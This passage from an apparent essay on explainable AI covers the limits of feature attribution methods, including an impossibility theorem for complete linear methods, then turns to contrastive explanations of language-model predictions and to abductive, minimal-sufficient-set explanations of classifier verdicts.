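| A, with both inputs lowered to 0.2 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both true scores are below the threshold of 0.5, so both verdicts flip. The gradient and LIME predict the flip in B but miss the one in A. The formula from Shapley values does the opposite.

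The gradient succeeds with B because its formula, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is the same as B's wherever the inputs add up to at least 1. The formula therefore stays exact well past the point where the verdict flips, and it meets all of Woodward's conditions. For A, the gradient's formula is the constant 1. This gives the right score at (1, 1) but implies that no change to the inputs would flip the verdict, so it fails the third condition.

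LIME does better with A if z keeps its usual meaning. With one sign missing, the formula gives 7/9, above the threshold, and with both missing it gives 4/9, below the threshold. Both verdicts are correct. If G is a rule about which signs are present, LIME's formula explains A's verdict in Woodward's minimal sense.

The second premise is therefore too strong if it covers everything these methods calculate. But the attribution itself is only the pair (1/3, 1/3), which leaves out the constant 4/9 and the threshold, both part of the rule that explains A's verdict. In *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019), White and d'Avila Garcez make a related criticism of LIME, which displays its coefficients but not the value its formula predicts. When they recovered these values for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, about 20% differed from the forest's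 probability by more than 0.4. An error that large can put the formula's prediction on the wrong side of the threshold for the input it should explain, which breaks Woodward's second condition. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that a formula for answering what-if questions must be fitted to data that extends as far as the nearest points where the verdict changes.

Many local formulas are accurate only for changes that leave the verdict the same. The classifier in the first example gave the horse photograph a probability of about 0.84 for "horse". Suppose the gradient is accurate only for changes that keep this probability between 0.82 and 0.86. The score varies within that range, so the gradient can help explain why it is 0.84. But the verdict is "horse" throughout, so the gradient doesn't show what would have changed it.

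Amparore and colleagues measured how well local formulas locate the point where a model's verdict changes. They found the nearest point at which the formula predicts a score of exactly 0.5, then ran the real model on it. In one example, a small neural network gave a heart-risk score of 0.81 to a fictional patient, a 49-year-old woman who smoked. The nearest point found with a SHAP-based formula differed from her data in three features, including a systolic blood pressure of 125.5 instead of 235. With those changes, the network's score fell to about 0.49, close to the predicted 0.5.

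This example was chosen because the formula worked well on it. On 100 test cases from a drug-use dataset, formulas from LIME and SHAP located the point where the verdict changes well for linear and logistic models, but poorly for a small neural network and two other kinds of classifier whose boundaries can curve.

An attribution's ranking doesn't show which features could change the verdict, though people often use only the ranking and assume that changing the top feature would do so. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that outputs yes when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. At (1, 1) the score is 0.55, and x₁ contributes far more to it than x₂. But the score is only just above the threshold, so lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 flips the verdict, as does lowering x₁ alone to 0.88.

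They also tested rankings from LIME and SHAP on three datasets about income and credit. For 200 test inputs from each dataset, a search program tried to flip the verdict by altering only one of the three top-ranked features. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, it succeeded less than 50% of the time with each of the three, and often less than 30%. When it could alter only the features outside the top three, it succeeded almost every time. Having more features to alter probably accounts for much of this difference. Higher-ranked features usually had higher success rates. On a dataset of loans where one feature, the lender's own grade, dominated, the program could nearly always flip the verdict by changing only LIME's top feature.

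Attributions can also help people answer what-if questions. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal describe a model that classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a small negative weight to "sucks". Participants then predicted the verdict on a version that replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept the positive words. Five of six responses correctly predicted no change, up from three of six before participants saw explanations from LIME or a second method. Hase and Bansal picked this example as a success, so it doesn't show how often such reasoning works.

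### An impossibility theorem

Switching to another method may not avoid these failures. Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large class of methods cannot guarantee the right answers, including every method that is complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. "Linear" here means that if one model's score is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs.

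The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about how a model behaves within some range of the input, such as "Would raising this feature by 0.1 flip the verdict?" A user sees the attribution and answers by any method, possibly with some randomness. Sensitivity is the probability that the user says yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of saying no when the true answer is no. For each, Bilodeau and colleagues take the lowest value over all the models in the class under consideration. They prove that

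specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing reaches the limit. For example, someone who ignores the attribution and says yes at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorem assumes a moderately rich class of models, such as neural networks. Roughly, this means that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the question is about.

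Two networks with a single input x illustrate the idea of the proof. Network D's score is x. Network E's score rises as 3x until x = 0.25, then falls as 1 − x. Both networks flag inputs that score at least 0.5. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 0.5, both score 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input, so both flag the input, and every complete method attributes 0.5 to the feature in both. If x increases to 0.6, D scores 0.6 and still flags the input, but E scores 0.4 and does not.

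A user who sees only the attribution must treat the two networks alike. If the user says "yes, it would flip" with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for E and 1 − p for D. Sensitivity is then at most p and specificity at most 1 − p, which gives the inequality.

The same trick works for any attribution and any behaviour near the input. Suppose we add to E a correction that is zero from x = 0.4 upwards but equals 3.5 at the baseline. E's behaviour between 0.4 and 0.6 is unchanged, but its attribution falls from 0.5 to −3. With several features, we can add a separate correction for each. Because the attribution method is linear, the corrections' attributions add to the original ones, so we can set every attribution to any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

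Gradients avoid this problem because they depend only on the model right at the input, where the corrections are zero. At x = 0.5 the slope is 1 for D and −1 for E, which correctly distinguishes them. A nonzero gradient therefore gives the direction in which the score will move for small enough changes, but it can mislead about larger ones. Judging by E's slope, lowering x should raise the score, and it does until x reaches 0.25. But at x = 0.1 the score is only 0.3, and the verdict has flipped.

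The theorem is about the worst case. It shows that every way of reading these attributions fails on some models in the class, but not that the models people actually train are among them. Background knowledge can also remove the problem. A user who knows that a model is linear can get its exact slopes from Integrated Gradients and use them with the score to answer every what-if question. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about the average case, but any average depends on how likely one assumes each model to be.

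The theorem also applies to practical tasks, such as finding features a model should not rely on and finding changes that would get a person a better verdict. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has defined such a task precisely, running the model many times can work better than many more complex attribution methods.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit for collinear features, which carry overlapping information. No ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and the order of a collinear pair is a coin flip. (Completeness here is a property of rankings, not the adding-up property of attributions.) They checked the result with 305 theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their remedy is to average SHAP values over an ensemble.

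### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. To find out whether a weaker first sign would have changed B's verdict at (1, 1), one can run B with x₁ at 0.9, 0.8 and so on. B stops flagging between 0.5 and 0.4. A's verdict doesn't change even at x₁ = 0, but if both inputs are lowered together, A stops flagging when they fall below 0.25. Ten or twenty runs are enough to distinguish the two networks, which cannot be done with Integrated Gradients or Shapley values.

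With more features, one can sample changes at random from the range of interest. If at least 1% of the changes in that range would flip the verdict, the chance that 500 random samples all miss them is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. So if none of the 500 flips the verdict, flips in that range are probably rarer than 1%. Running 500 samples takes little compute for a credit model but could take a lot for a large language model.

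Someone still has to choose which changes to try. Altering single pixels of the dragonfly photograph might never flip the verdict, while changing the shovel's colour flips it immediately. Watson and Floridi note that one could in principle learn a model's complete behaviour by asking enough what-if questions, but that this is infeasible when features vary continuously.

Neither a list of answers nor the single fact about the slower baseball is an explanation by Buijsman's standard. A person also has to find a rule that fits the answers, such as "mostly yellow" for the banana verdict, and then test it on inputs not used to find it. An attribution can suggest where to look for that rule. For example, a highlighted shovel would be a good reason to try changing the shovel's colour.

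## Why this verdict rather than another

The classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana". If Buijsman is right about the cause, the yellow explains why the label was "banana" rather than "dragonfly". It does much less to explain why the label was "banana" rather than "lemon", since lemons are yellow too. An ordinary saliency map for "banana" is the same whichever question the user is asking.

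### Foils and differences

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Three things determine the question: a topic, which is the statement to be explained; a contrast class, which is the topic together with its alternatives; and a relevance relation, which is the kind of reason wanted, such as a prior event or a motive. For example, "Eve offered him an apple" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, but an explanation of why he ate it rather than refusing it has to mention his motives.

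A good answer favours the topic over its alternatives. Van Fraassen points out that an answer can do this even if it makes the topic less probable, as long as it lowers the probability of the alternatives more. The same can happen in a classifier. Suppose a photograph's dim light lowers the horse score by 1 and the cow score by 3. A map of the horse score shows the light as evidence against "horse", even though the light widens the lead of "horse" over "cow" by 2.

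Peter Lipton proposed a test for such answers, the Difference Condition. To explain why P (the fact) rather than Q (the foil), one must cite a cause of P and "the absence of a corresponding event in the history ...", as Miller (2018) quotes it in *Contrastive Explanation*. The history of not-Q is what actually happened in the case where Q did not occur.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a brain disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it. In another of his examples, a drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India had one when other countries with the same drought did not. The government's failure to store food might explain the difference between countries.

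David Lewis had proposed a different test, in which we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that if Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

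Foils also help with fixing things. Suppose a car is belching black smoke. A complete derivation of the smoke would list many causes that the car also needs to run, and removing one of those could stop the engine. Lipton notes that, for a repair, it is much more useful to know what makes the car smoke instead of running normally. Similarly, an engineer debugging a model needs to know what makes it give the wrong verdict instead of the right one.

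Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people's explanations are contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another, even when nobody states the alternative. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who disagree because they think some plain why-questions come from curiosity and ask for the whole chain of causes. But someone surprised by a model's verdict usually expected a particular alternative. Miller gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a picture "crow". Highlighting the beak, feathers and wings would not help someone who asks why the label wasn't "magpie", because magpies have all of these.

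### The contrasts already inside a map

Many attribution methods make a comparison that the user may not notice. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline takes the difference between the model's "horse" score for a photograph and its "horse" score for a black image, and divides that difference among the pixels. Few people who ask why the model answered "horse" want to know why the photograph scored higher than a black image.

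SHAP compares the score with the model's average output, which may not be the comparison the user needs. Suppose a lender's linear model approves applicants who score at least 0.5. The average score is 0.4, and a rejected applicant scores 0.3. Her SHAP values add up to −0.1, the gap between her score and the average. She wants to know why the lender rejected her rather than approving her, but the lender would reject the average applicant too. If her savings equal the average, they get a SHAP value of zero, even if every approved applicant had far larger savings.

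Asking why a model chose "horse" rather than "cow" means comparing two of its outputs for the same input. A map of the horse score alone can't answer that question, whatever the baseline, because changing the baseline only changes which input the original is compared with.

### Subtracting the foil's score

The obvious remedy is to attribute the difference between two scores. In models that turn scores into probabilities with powers of *e*, this difference determines the ratio of the two probabilities. The horse photograph scored 4 for "horse" and 2 for "cow", a difference of 2, so "horse" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as probable as "cow". The scores of other classes don't affect this ratio.

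Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied the idea to language models, where the verdict is the next word and there are tens of thousands of possible foils. Write P(x) for the score of the word the model chose, Q(x) for the score of the foil, and xᵢₖ for entry k in the embedding of token i. Their contrastive gradient norm adds up the sizes of the slopes:

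φᵢ = Σₖ |∂(P − Q)/∂xᵢₖ|

Contrastive gradient times input keeps the signs:

φᵢ = Σₖ xᵢₖ × ∂(P − Q)/∂xᵢₖ

Contrastive erasure, a form of occlusion, replaces the token's embedding with zeros:

φᵢ = [P(x) − P(x without i)] − [Q(x) − Q(x without i)]

The last two are the ordinary attribution for the chosen word minus the one for the foil. The same subtraction works for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, but not for the gradient norm. The norm discards signs, so the two words' scores have to be subtracted before it is computed.

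In Yin and Neubig's main example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The table applies erasure to this sentence, using invented scores of 8 for "barking" and 5 for each of the foils, "crying" and "walking". The first three columns of numbers show how far each score drops when one word is erased. The last two subtract each foil's drop from the drop for "barking".

| Word erased | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
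|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". An ordinary map gives the most weight to "from", which accurately reflects that the next word should end in "-ing". But all three candidates have that ending, so the map doesn't explain why "barking" beat the other two. Only "dog" should favour "barking" over "crying". Only "stop" should favour it over "walking", since people walk dogs but seldom ask anyone to stop a pleasant activity. Yin and Neubig's contrastive maps of a real model showed this pattern.

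They also clustered thousands of foils by the maps each one produced. When the chosen word was "black", one cluster contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". The context that favours "black" over "green" evidently differs from the context that favours it over "Italian".

### Grammar and guessing games

Yin and Neubig tested the maps on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself", so a good map explaining why the model chose "themselves" over "herself" should rank "teenagers" highly. They scored each map as 1 divided by the rank of its highest-ranked relevant word, then averaged the scores over sentences, so a perfect method scores 1.

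On this pattern, gradient times input for GPT-2 scored 0.497, while random numbers scored 0.741 on these short sentences. The contrastive version scored 0.860, and contrastive erasure scored 0.951. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive maps did better overall for both GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo, but their full results are uneven. The table shows on how many of the 11 sentence patterns the contrastive version of each method beat the ordinary one.

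| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient times input | 7 | 3 |
| Erasure | 9 | 9 |

For GPT-2, the contrastive versions of both gradient methods did worse than the ordinary versions on the same four patterns. In all four, the relevant word usually came right before the word to be explained, as in "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where "this" rules out "mice". Ordinary gradient times input scored 0.984 on that pattern, against 0.507 for the contrastive version. But it tends to highlight the preceding word whatever the question, so it may have picked out "this" because of its position rather than because it rules out "mice".

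A deeper weakness of the test is that the rules of grammar determine which word *should* decide the prediction, but a model may use a different one. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, dropped two of the patterns for this reason. In "Many people have hidden away", both "many" and "people" are plural, so the model could be using either to predict "have". High scores on the grammar test are therefore better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

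Ferrando and colleagues also found that the choice of method still matters once the foil is fixed. They examined why GPT-2 preferred "has" over "have" in a sentence whose subject was "report". The three contrastive methods above gave different explanations, and none picked out "report". A method that followed each word's contribution through the network's layers did, and it matched the grammatical evidence better across their datasets.

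Yin and Neubig then asked whether the maps help people predict a model's output. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the start of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had predicted. They gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2's prediction was wrong in half the cases, so the students could not succeed just by picking the correct word.

| Map shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses where GPT-2 was wrong | Maps rated useful |
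|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Making the maps contrastive raised students' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, students with contrastive maps did little better than chance. For erasure, the share of maps that students called useful rose by 18 points, far more than their accuracy did.

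### Explaining the mistakes of newer models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the grammar test uses short sentences. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried contrastive maps on mistakes that newer models made in standard benchmarks of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. Most of the work used small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token in the output and a foil that would have corrected the answer. They then used a version of LRP to attribute the difference between the two tokens' scores to the words of the prompt.

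The researchers found a usable pair of tokens for 40.7% of the failures in mathematics but only 17.0% to 20.8% in the other three benchmarks. In instruction-following and agent tasks, they excluded about two thirds of all failures because no suitable foil existed. A user can ask why the model gave this answer rather than a correct one, but the two answers often don't diverge at a single word.

In 23 of the 57 usable failures in instruction-following, coding and mathematics, the map gave no clue to the mistake. Some of these made more sense once Tan and colleagues traced the contributions layer by layer, but many of the mathematical ones did not. A heatmap over the prompt cannot show how the model calculated a power, as in one case where it had written that 1.0175 to the power 20 is about 1.4 and gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1.

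The 34 successes depend on human judgement about what counts as a clue. Two annotators agreed on only 71% of the instruction-following cases and about half of the others before they discussed their criteria. Agreement on the coding cases later reached 88%.

Another test relied less on judgement. Tan and colleagues took 60 failures from all four benchmarks and masked the highest-ranked words one by one until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took 1.7 words on average, while an ordinary gradient method needed 3.7. So the highlighted words did affect the mistake, although a model that no longer prefers one wrong token may still not choose the right one.

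The most common diagnosis was that a relevant word had too little influence. For example, one prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. On its map, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, but on the 4-billion-parameter model's map it clearly did. This comparison comes close to what Lipton asked for, because it finds an influence in one actual case that is missing from another. The smaller model's map alone could not have shown this, since a word with no colour might be irrelevant.

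### Pairs of image classes

For images, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) replaces pixels with "concepts", which are recurring patterns in the activity of a late layer. An algorithm extracts ten for each class, and Integrated Gradients then divides the difference between two class scores among the concepts.

In one of their examples, the network labels an image "beagle" rather than "English foxhound". Some concepts that strongly affect the beagle score barely affect this choice, because they raise the foxhound score as well. One "beagle" concept even favours "foxhound". Splitting each concept's contribution into its effects on the two scores shows this. When the alternative is a Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network less often confuses with beagles, more of the concepts clearly favour "beagle".

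Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts changed the score difference in the predicted direction more than removing two random ones. The advantage over a non-contrastive ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. Visser and colleagues advise caution about the exact numbers, because rebuilding the layer's activity from ten concepts loses information.

The method also makes two comparisons, one between the model's verdict and a foil class that the user chooses, and one between the image and a baseline with none of the ten concepts. The numbers therefore explain why "beagle" leads "foxhound" by more than it would if every concept were absent. Someone comparing two hounds may not care about the baseline.

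### A second input

A contrastive map gives a clear answer to a specific question, which an ordinary map often fails to do, but it fits Lewis's test better than Lipton's. In the invented scores, "dog" raises the score for "barking" and doesn't affect the score for "crying", so it is a cause of the verdict that would not have been a cause of the foil. "From" fails Lewis's test because it supports both. Lipton's condition also requires an event that is missing from the foil's case, but here the foil has no separate case, because the model processed only one sentence and "dog" was in it throughout.

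Lipton's objection to Lewis applies here too. Suppose a sentence mentions both a dog and a baby, and "dog" raises the score for "barking" by 3 while "baby" raises the score for "crying" by 3. The map correctly marks "dog" as evidence for "barking" and "baby" as evidence against it. But "dog" no longer explains why the model chose "barking" over "crying", just as an invitation from Monash doesn't explain why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford if Oxford invited him too. The map doesn't show that the two words play matching roles, so readers have to notice this themselves.

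Lipton admitted that his model applies easily only when comparing two actual cases. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, although no second thermometer is involved. He also did not specify what makes an absent event the "corresponding" one. Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis has no bearing on why he chose Monash over Oxford. In *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem*, Lavelle and Botterill (2013) argue that a small amendment to the condition can settle which absences are explanatory.

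A defender of contrastive maps can supply the missing case by adding a similar input that does get the foil as its verdict. Miller distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is hypothetical, from "Why P here but Q there?", where both occurred. Suppose the model continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking" and "Can you stop the baby from" with "crying". Only the words "dog" and "baby" differ, so "dog" is a cause of "barking" that is absent from the foil's case. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates a formal definition in which the explanation is a pair of values, one for each side of the contrast.

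The two inputs should be as alike as possible, because whatever they share cannot explain why the verdicts differ. Lipton said the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, such as Smith with paresis and Smith as he would have been without it. Doctors can only compare Smith with another patient, Jones. But an engineer can come close to the ideal by changing one word or one patch of a photograph and running the same model again.

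A pair of inputs still does not show how the difference produced the verdict. According to *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a single generalisation explains cases like Smith and Jones. For them, it is the link between syphilis and paresis. A pair of inputs contains no such rule, so it falls short of Buijsman's standard. It can also fit several rules equally well.

Networks A and B both flag a payment at (1, 1) but not one at (0.2, 0.2), so the second payment can serve as the foil input for both. With that baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 0.3 to each sign in A and 0.5 to each sign in B. The foil input scores 0.4 in A and 0 in B, so adding one sign's share gives 0.7 and 0.5. These totals suggest that one strong sign is enough to get a payment flagged in either network. A does flag a payment at (1, 0.2), but B scores it only 0.2 and lets it through.

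## Inferring the best explanation, and proving which inputs suffice

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values cannot show which of networks A and B needs both warning signs to flag a payment. To find out, one could guess a rule and test it, or use the network's formula to prove which inputs are enough to guarantee the verdict. Researchers in explainable AI call both procedures "abductive", although only the second produces a theorem rather than a conjecture.

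### Two meanings of "abductive"

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed abduction in the 1860s, at first calling it "hypothesis", as a kind of reasoning distinct from deduction and induction. *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference* (Medianovskyi and Pietarinen, 2022) describes the version he gave in a 1903 lecture. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be a matter of course. So there is reason to suspect that A is true. The reasoning goes from an effect back to a possible cause.

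In 1965 Gilbert Harman described a bolder step, "inference to the best explanation", which means comparing the available explanations and accepting the one that best explains the evidence. Lipton, who proposed the Difference Condition, later defended it in a book. He distinguished the most likely explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. An interpretation of a heatmap can easily be lovely in this sense and still be false.

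Medianovskyi and Pietarinen think it is a mistake to equate Peirce's abduction with Harman's inference, because abduction supplies candidate explanations and finding out which fits best takes further evidence. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, include both in one longer process. A person notices something surprising, thinks of possible explanations, judges how plausible they are, chooses one, and keeps testing it while still treating it as tentative.

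In logic, "abduction" also means working backwards, from a theory and an observation to facts that, together with the theory, logically imply the observation. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a medical example. If the theory is that Covid-19 causes breathlessness, and the observation is that a patient is breathless, then "the patient has Covid-19" is an abductive explanation, because together with the theory it implies the breathlessness.

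For a classifier, the theory is the model's formula, the observation is the verdict, and the candidate facts are the values of the input features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that this fits the logicians' formal definition of abduction. Unlike the doctor in Bertossi's example, who doesn't know whether the patient has Covid-19, we already know the input's values and only need to find which of them are enough to imply the verdict. An abductive explanation in this sense therefore contains no guess. It is much like one of Hempel and Oppenheim's derivations without unnecessary premises such as the hex on the salt.

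### A heatmap as evidence

For Peirce or Harman, a heatmap would be a fact to be explained, and the explanation would be a hypothesis about the model. Boge and Mosig discuss a network that Schuhmacher and colleagues trained to distinguish images of tumorous and healthy tissue. Its heatmaps highlighted coherent regions. The network might have learned to recognise cancerous cells, or it might have been responding to bright pixels. We would expect such heatmaps under either hypothesis.

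Schuhmacher and colleagues checked the tissue itself by comparing the highlighted regions with the tumour regions that a standard laboratory stain revealed. The results were consistent with the cancer hypothesis. Looking at the images again would have been a weaker check, since an image contains no molecular evidence of cancer.

To say how strongly such a result favours one hypothesis, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power that Schupbach and Sprenger proposed in 2011. The power of a hypothesis H to explain some new evidence E is

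[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H if E is true, given everything known beforehand, including the heatmap. The measure runs from −1 to 1. H explains E perfectly at 1, is irrelevant to E at 0, and would perfectly explain E's absence at −1.

Boge and Mosig say that new evidence E can rule out a rival to hypothesis H when three conditions hold. First, both hypotheses explain what was already known. Second, they are incompatible, or at least assuming one removes the other's explanatory power. Third, H's power to explain E is close to 1, and so is the rival's power to explain E's absence. Their example is Robert Brown's discovery that pollen grains in water never stop jiggling. A vital force in the pollen could have explained this, until Brown saw lifeless particles do the same.

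The table applies the measure to the tumour network, using invented probabilities. E is a match between the highlighted regions and the stained tumour. The two hypotheses start out equally probable, and there are no others.

| | Slides where tumours are usually bright | Slides with bright healthy tissue and dim tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a match if the network detects cancer | 0.9 | 0.9 |
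| Probability of a match if it detects brightness | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Power of "cancer" to explain a match | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Power of "brightness" to explain a mismatch | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "cancer" after a match | 0.56 | 0.90 |

In the right-hand column, the overall probability of a match is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A match raises the probability of "cancer" to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, and a mismatch lowers it to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The power is therefore (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. In the left-hand column, a network that detected brightness would usually highlight the tumour too, so a match is weak evidence. The stain is a good test only on tissue where the bright regions and the cancerous regions differ. An engineer could also brighten a healthy region in the image file and run the network again, without a laboratory.

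The 0.90 in the last row also depends on the list of hypotheses being complete. The network might really respond to crowded cell nuclei, which are common in tumours but also occur in inflamed healthy tissue. Suppose this third hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.2, the other two start with 0.4 each, and it predicts a match as strongly as "cancer" does. After a match on the right-hand slides, "cancer" has a probability of 0.62, "crowded nuclei" 0.31 and "brightness" 0.07. The stain has made brightness unlikely, but "cancer" is still exactly twice as probable as "crowded nuclei", as it was before. If nobody had thought of the nuclei, "cancer" would have been by far the most probable hypothesis and might still have been false. Philosophers call this the problem of the bad lot, because the best available explanation may only be the best of a poor selection. More slides of the same kind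 would not help distinguish "cancer" from "crowded nuclei", so the next test should use a slide of inflamed healthy tissue.

A hypothesis also gains little support from agreeing with what people already believed. In another of Boge and Mosig's examples, a network classified tumours by whether they had a certain defect in DNA repair. One heatmap highlighted mucus-rich regions, which biologists already linked to the defect. That link was part of the reason for reading the heatmap that way, so it could not also confirm the reading. They compare untested readings to the "just so stories" that Gould and Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology, where someone who tries hard enough can find a use for any trait.

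Feldmann and colleagues did better in a study of drug compounds. They trained models to predict whether a compound acts on two biological targets or only one. In several compounds that act on two, Shapley values highlighted a caffeine structure. If the models were treating caffeine as a sign of two targets, they should misclassify compounds that contain caffeine but act on only one. There were few such compounds, and the models misclassified almost all of them, which is evidence that a heatmap of a correct prediction could not have provided.

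### Who does the inferring

In all these cases a person thought of the hypotheses. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen make this their main complaint about attribution methods. A user learns that some features scored high and others low, and must then work out why the model reached its verdict. Deduction doesn't help, because the user doesn't know what produced the scores. Induction would mean collecting all the inputs with the same pattern of scores, which Medianovskyi and Pietarinen consider intractable. So the user relies on background knowledge and common sense, neither of which is in the attribution. They conclude that attributions are auxiliary data for finding explanations, and that any hypothesis drawn from them is acceptable only "on probation".

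Medianovskyi and Pietarinen are right that these methods don't output hypotheses. SHAP returns numbers, never a conjecture such as "the network responds to brightness". But an X-ray also leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, and doctors still benefit from having it. Similarly, a heatmap can be evidence for an explanation even if it shouldn't be called one. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen hoped that later systems would generate hypotheses themselves. A language model could suggest some today, but those hypotheses would still need to be tested on the same slides of inflamed tissue.

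### Sets of inputs that suffice

The logical approach avoids the bad lot because it does not depend on anyone's list of hypotheses. Let v be the input to be explained. A set S of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with v on those features gets the same verdict:

for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then verdict(x) = verdict(v)

The set is minimal if it stops being sufficient when any one feature is dropped. Logicians call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation.

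*On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) gives the example of a small model that predicts whether someone earns less than $50,000. The model adds numbers from three decision trees and outputs "less" if the total is negative. For a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the total is about −0.41. His education and hours form one minimal sufficient set. With those two fixed, the total stays negative, at −0.001 or lower, whatever his marital status, occupation, relationship and sex. His education and marital status form the only other minimal sufficient set.

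Each verdict also has contrastive sets, which answer the question of how it could have been different. A set Y is contrastive if the verdict can change when only the features in Y change:

for some x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and verdict(x) ≠ verdict(v)

Again, only the minimal sets count. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, someone could flip the verdict by changing the contrastive set while leaving the sufficient set alone, which contradicts its sufficiency. So every sufficient set contains at least one feature from each contrastive set. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal sets that do this, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Programs use this duality to find the minimal sets of one kind from those of the other.

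If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, explaining the three small networks' verdicts at (1, 1) requires checking only four inputs. A still flags the payment at (1, 0), so x₁ = 1 guarantees the verdict by itself, and by symmetry so does x₂ = 1. B does not flag it at (1, 0) or (0, 1), so neither sign is enough alone. C gives the same scores as A on all four inputs.

| Network | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets |
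|---|---|---|
| A | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |
| B | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| C | {x₁}, {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

This distinguishes B from A, which neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients could do. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) works through a four-feature decision tree that behaves like B. At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), features 2, 3 and 4 suffice for the verdict only together, and changing any one of them flips it.

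A and C still have the same sets at (1, 1) even if the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, because both networks score 1 whenever either input is 1. The sets therefore don't show that A flags a payment at (0.25, 0.25) and C does not.

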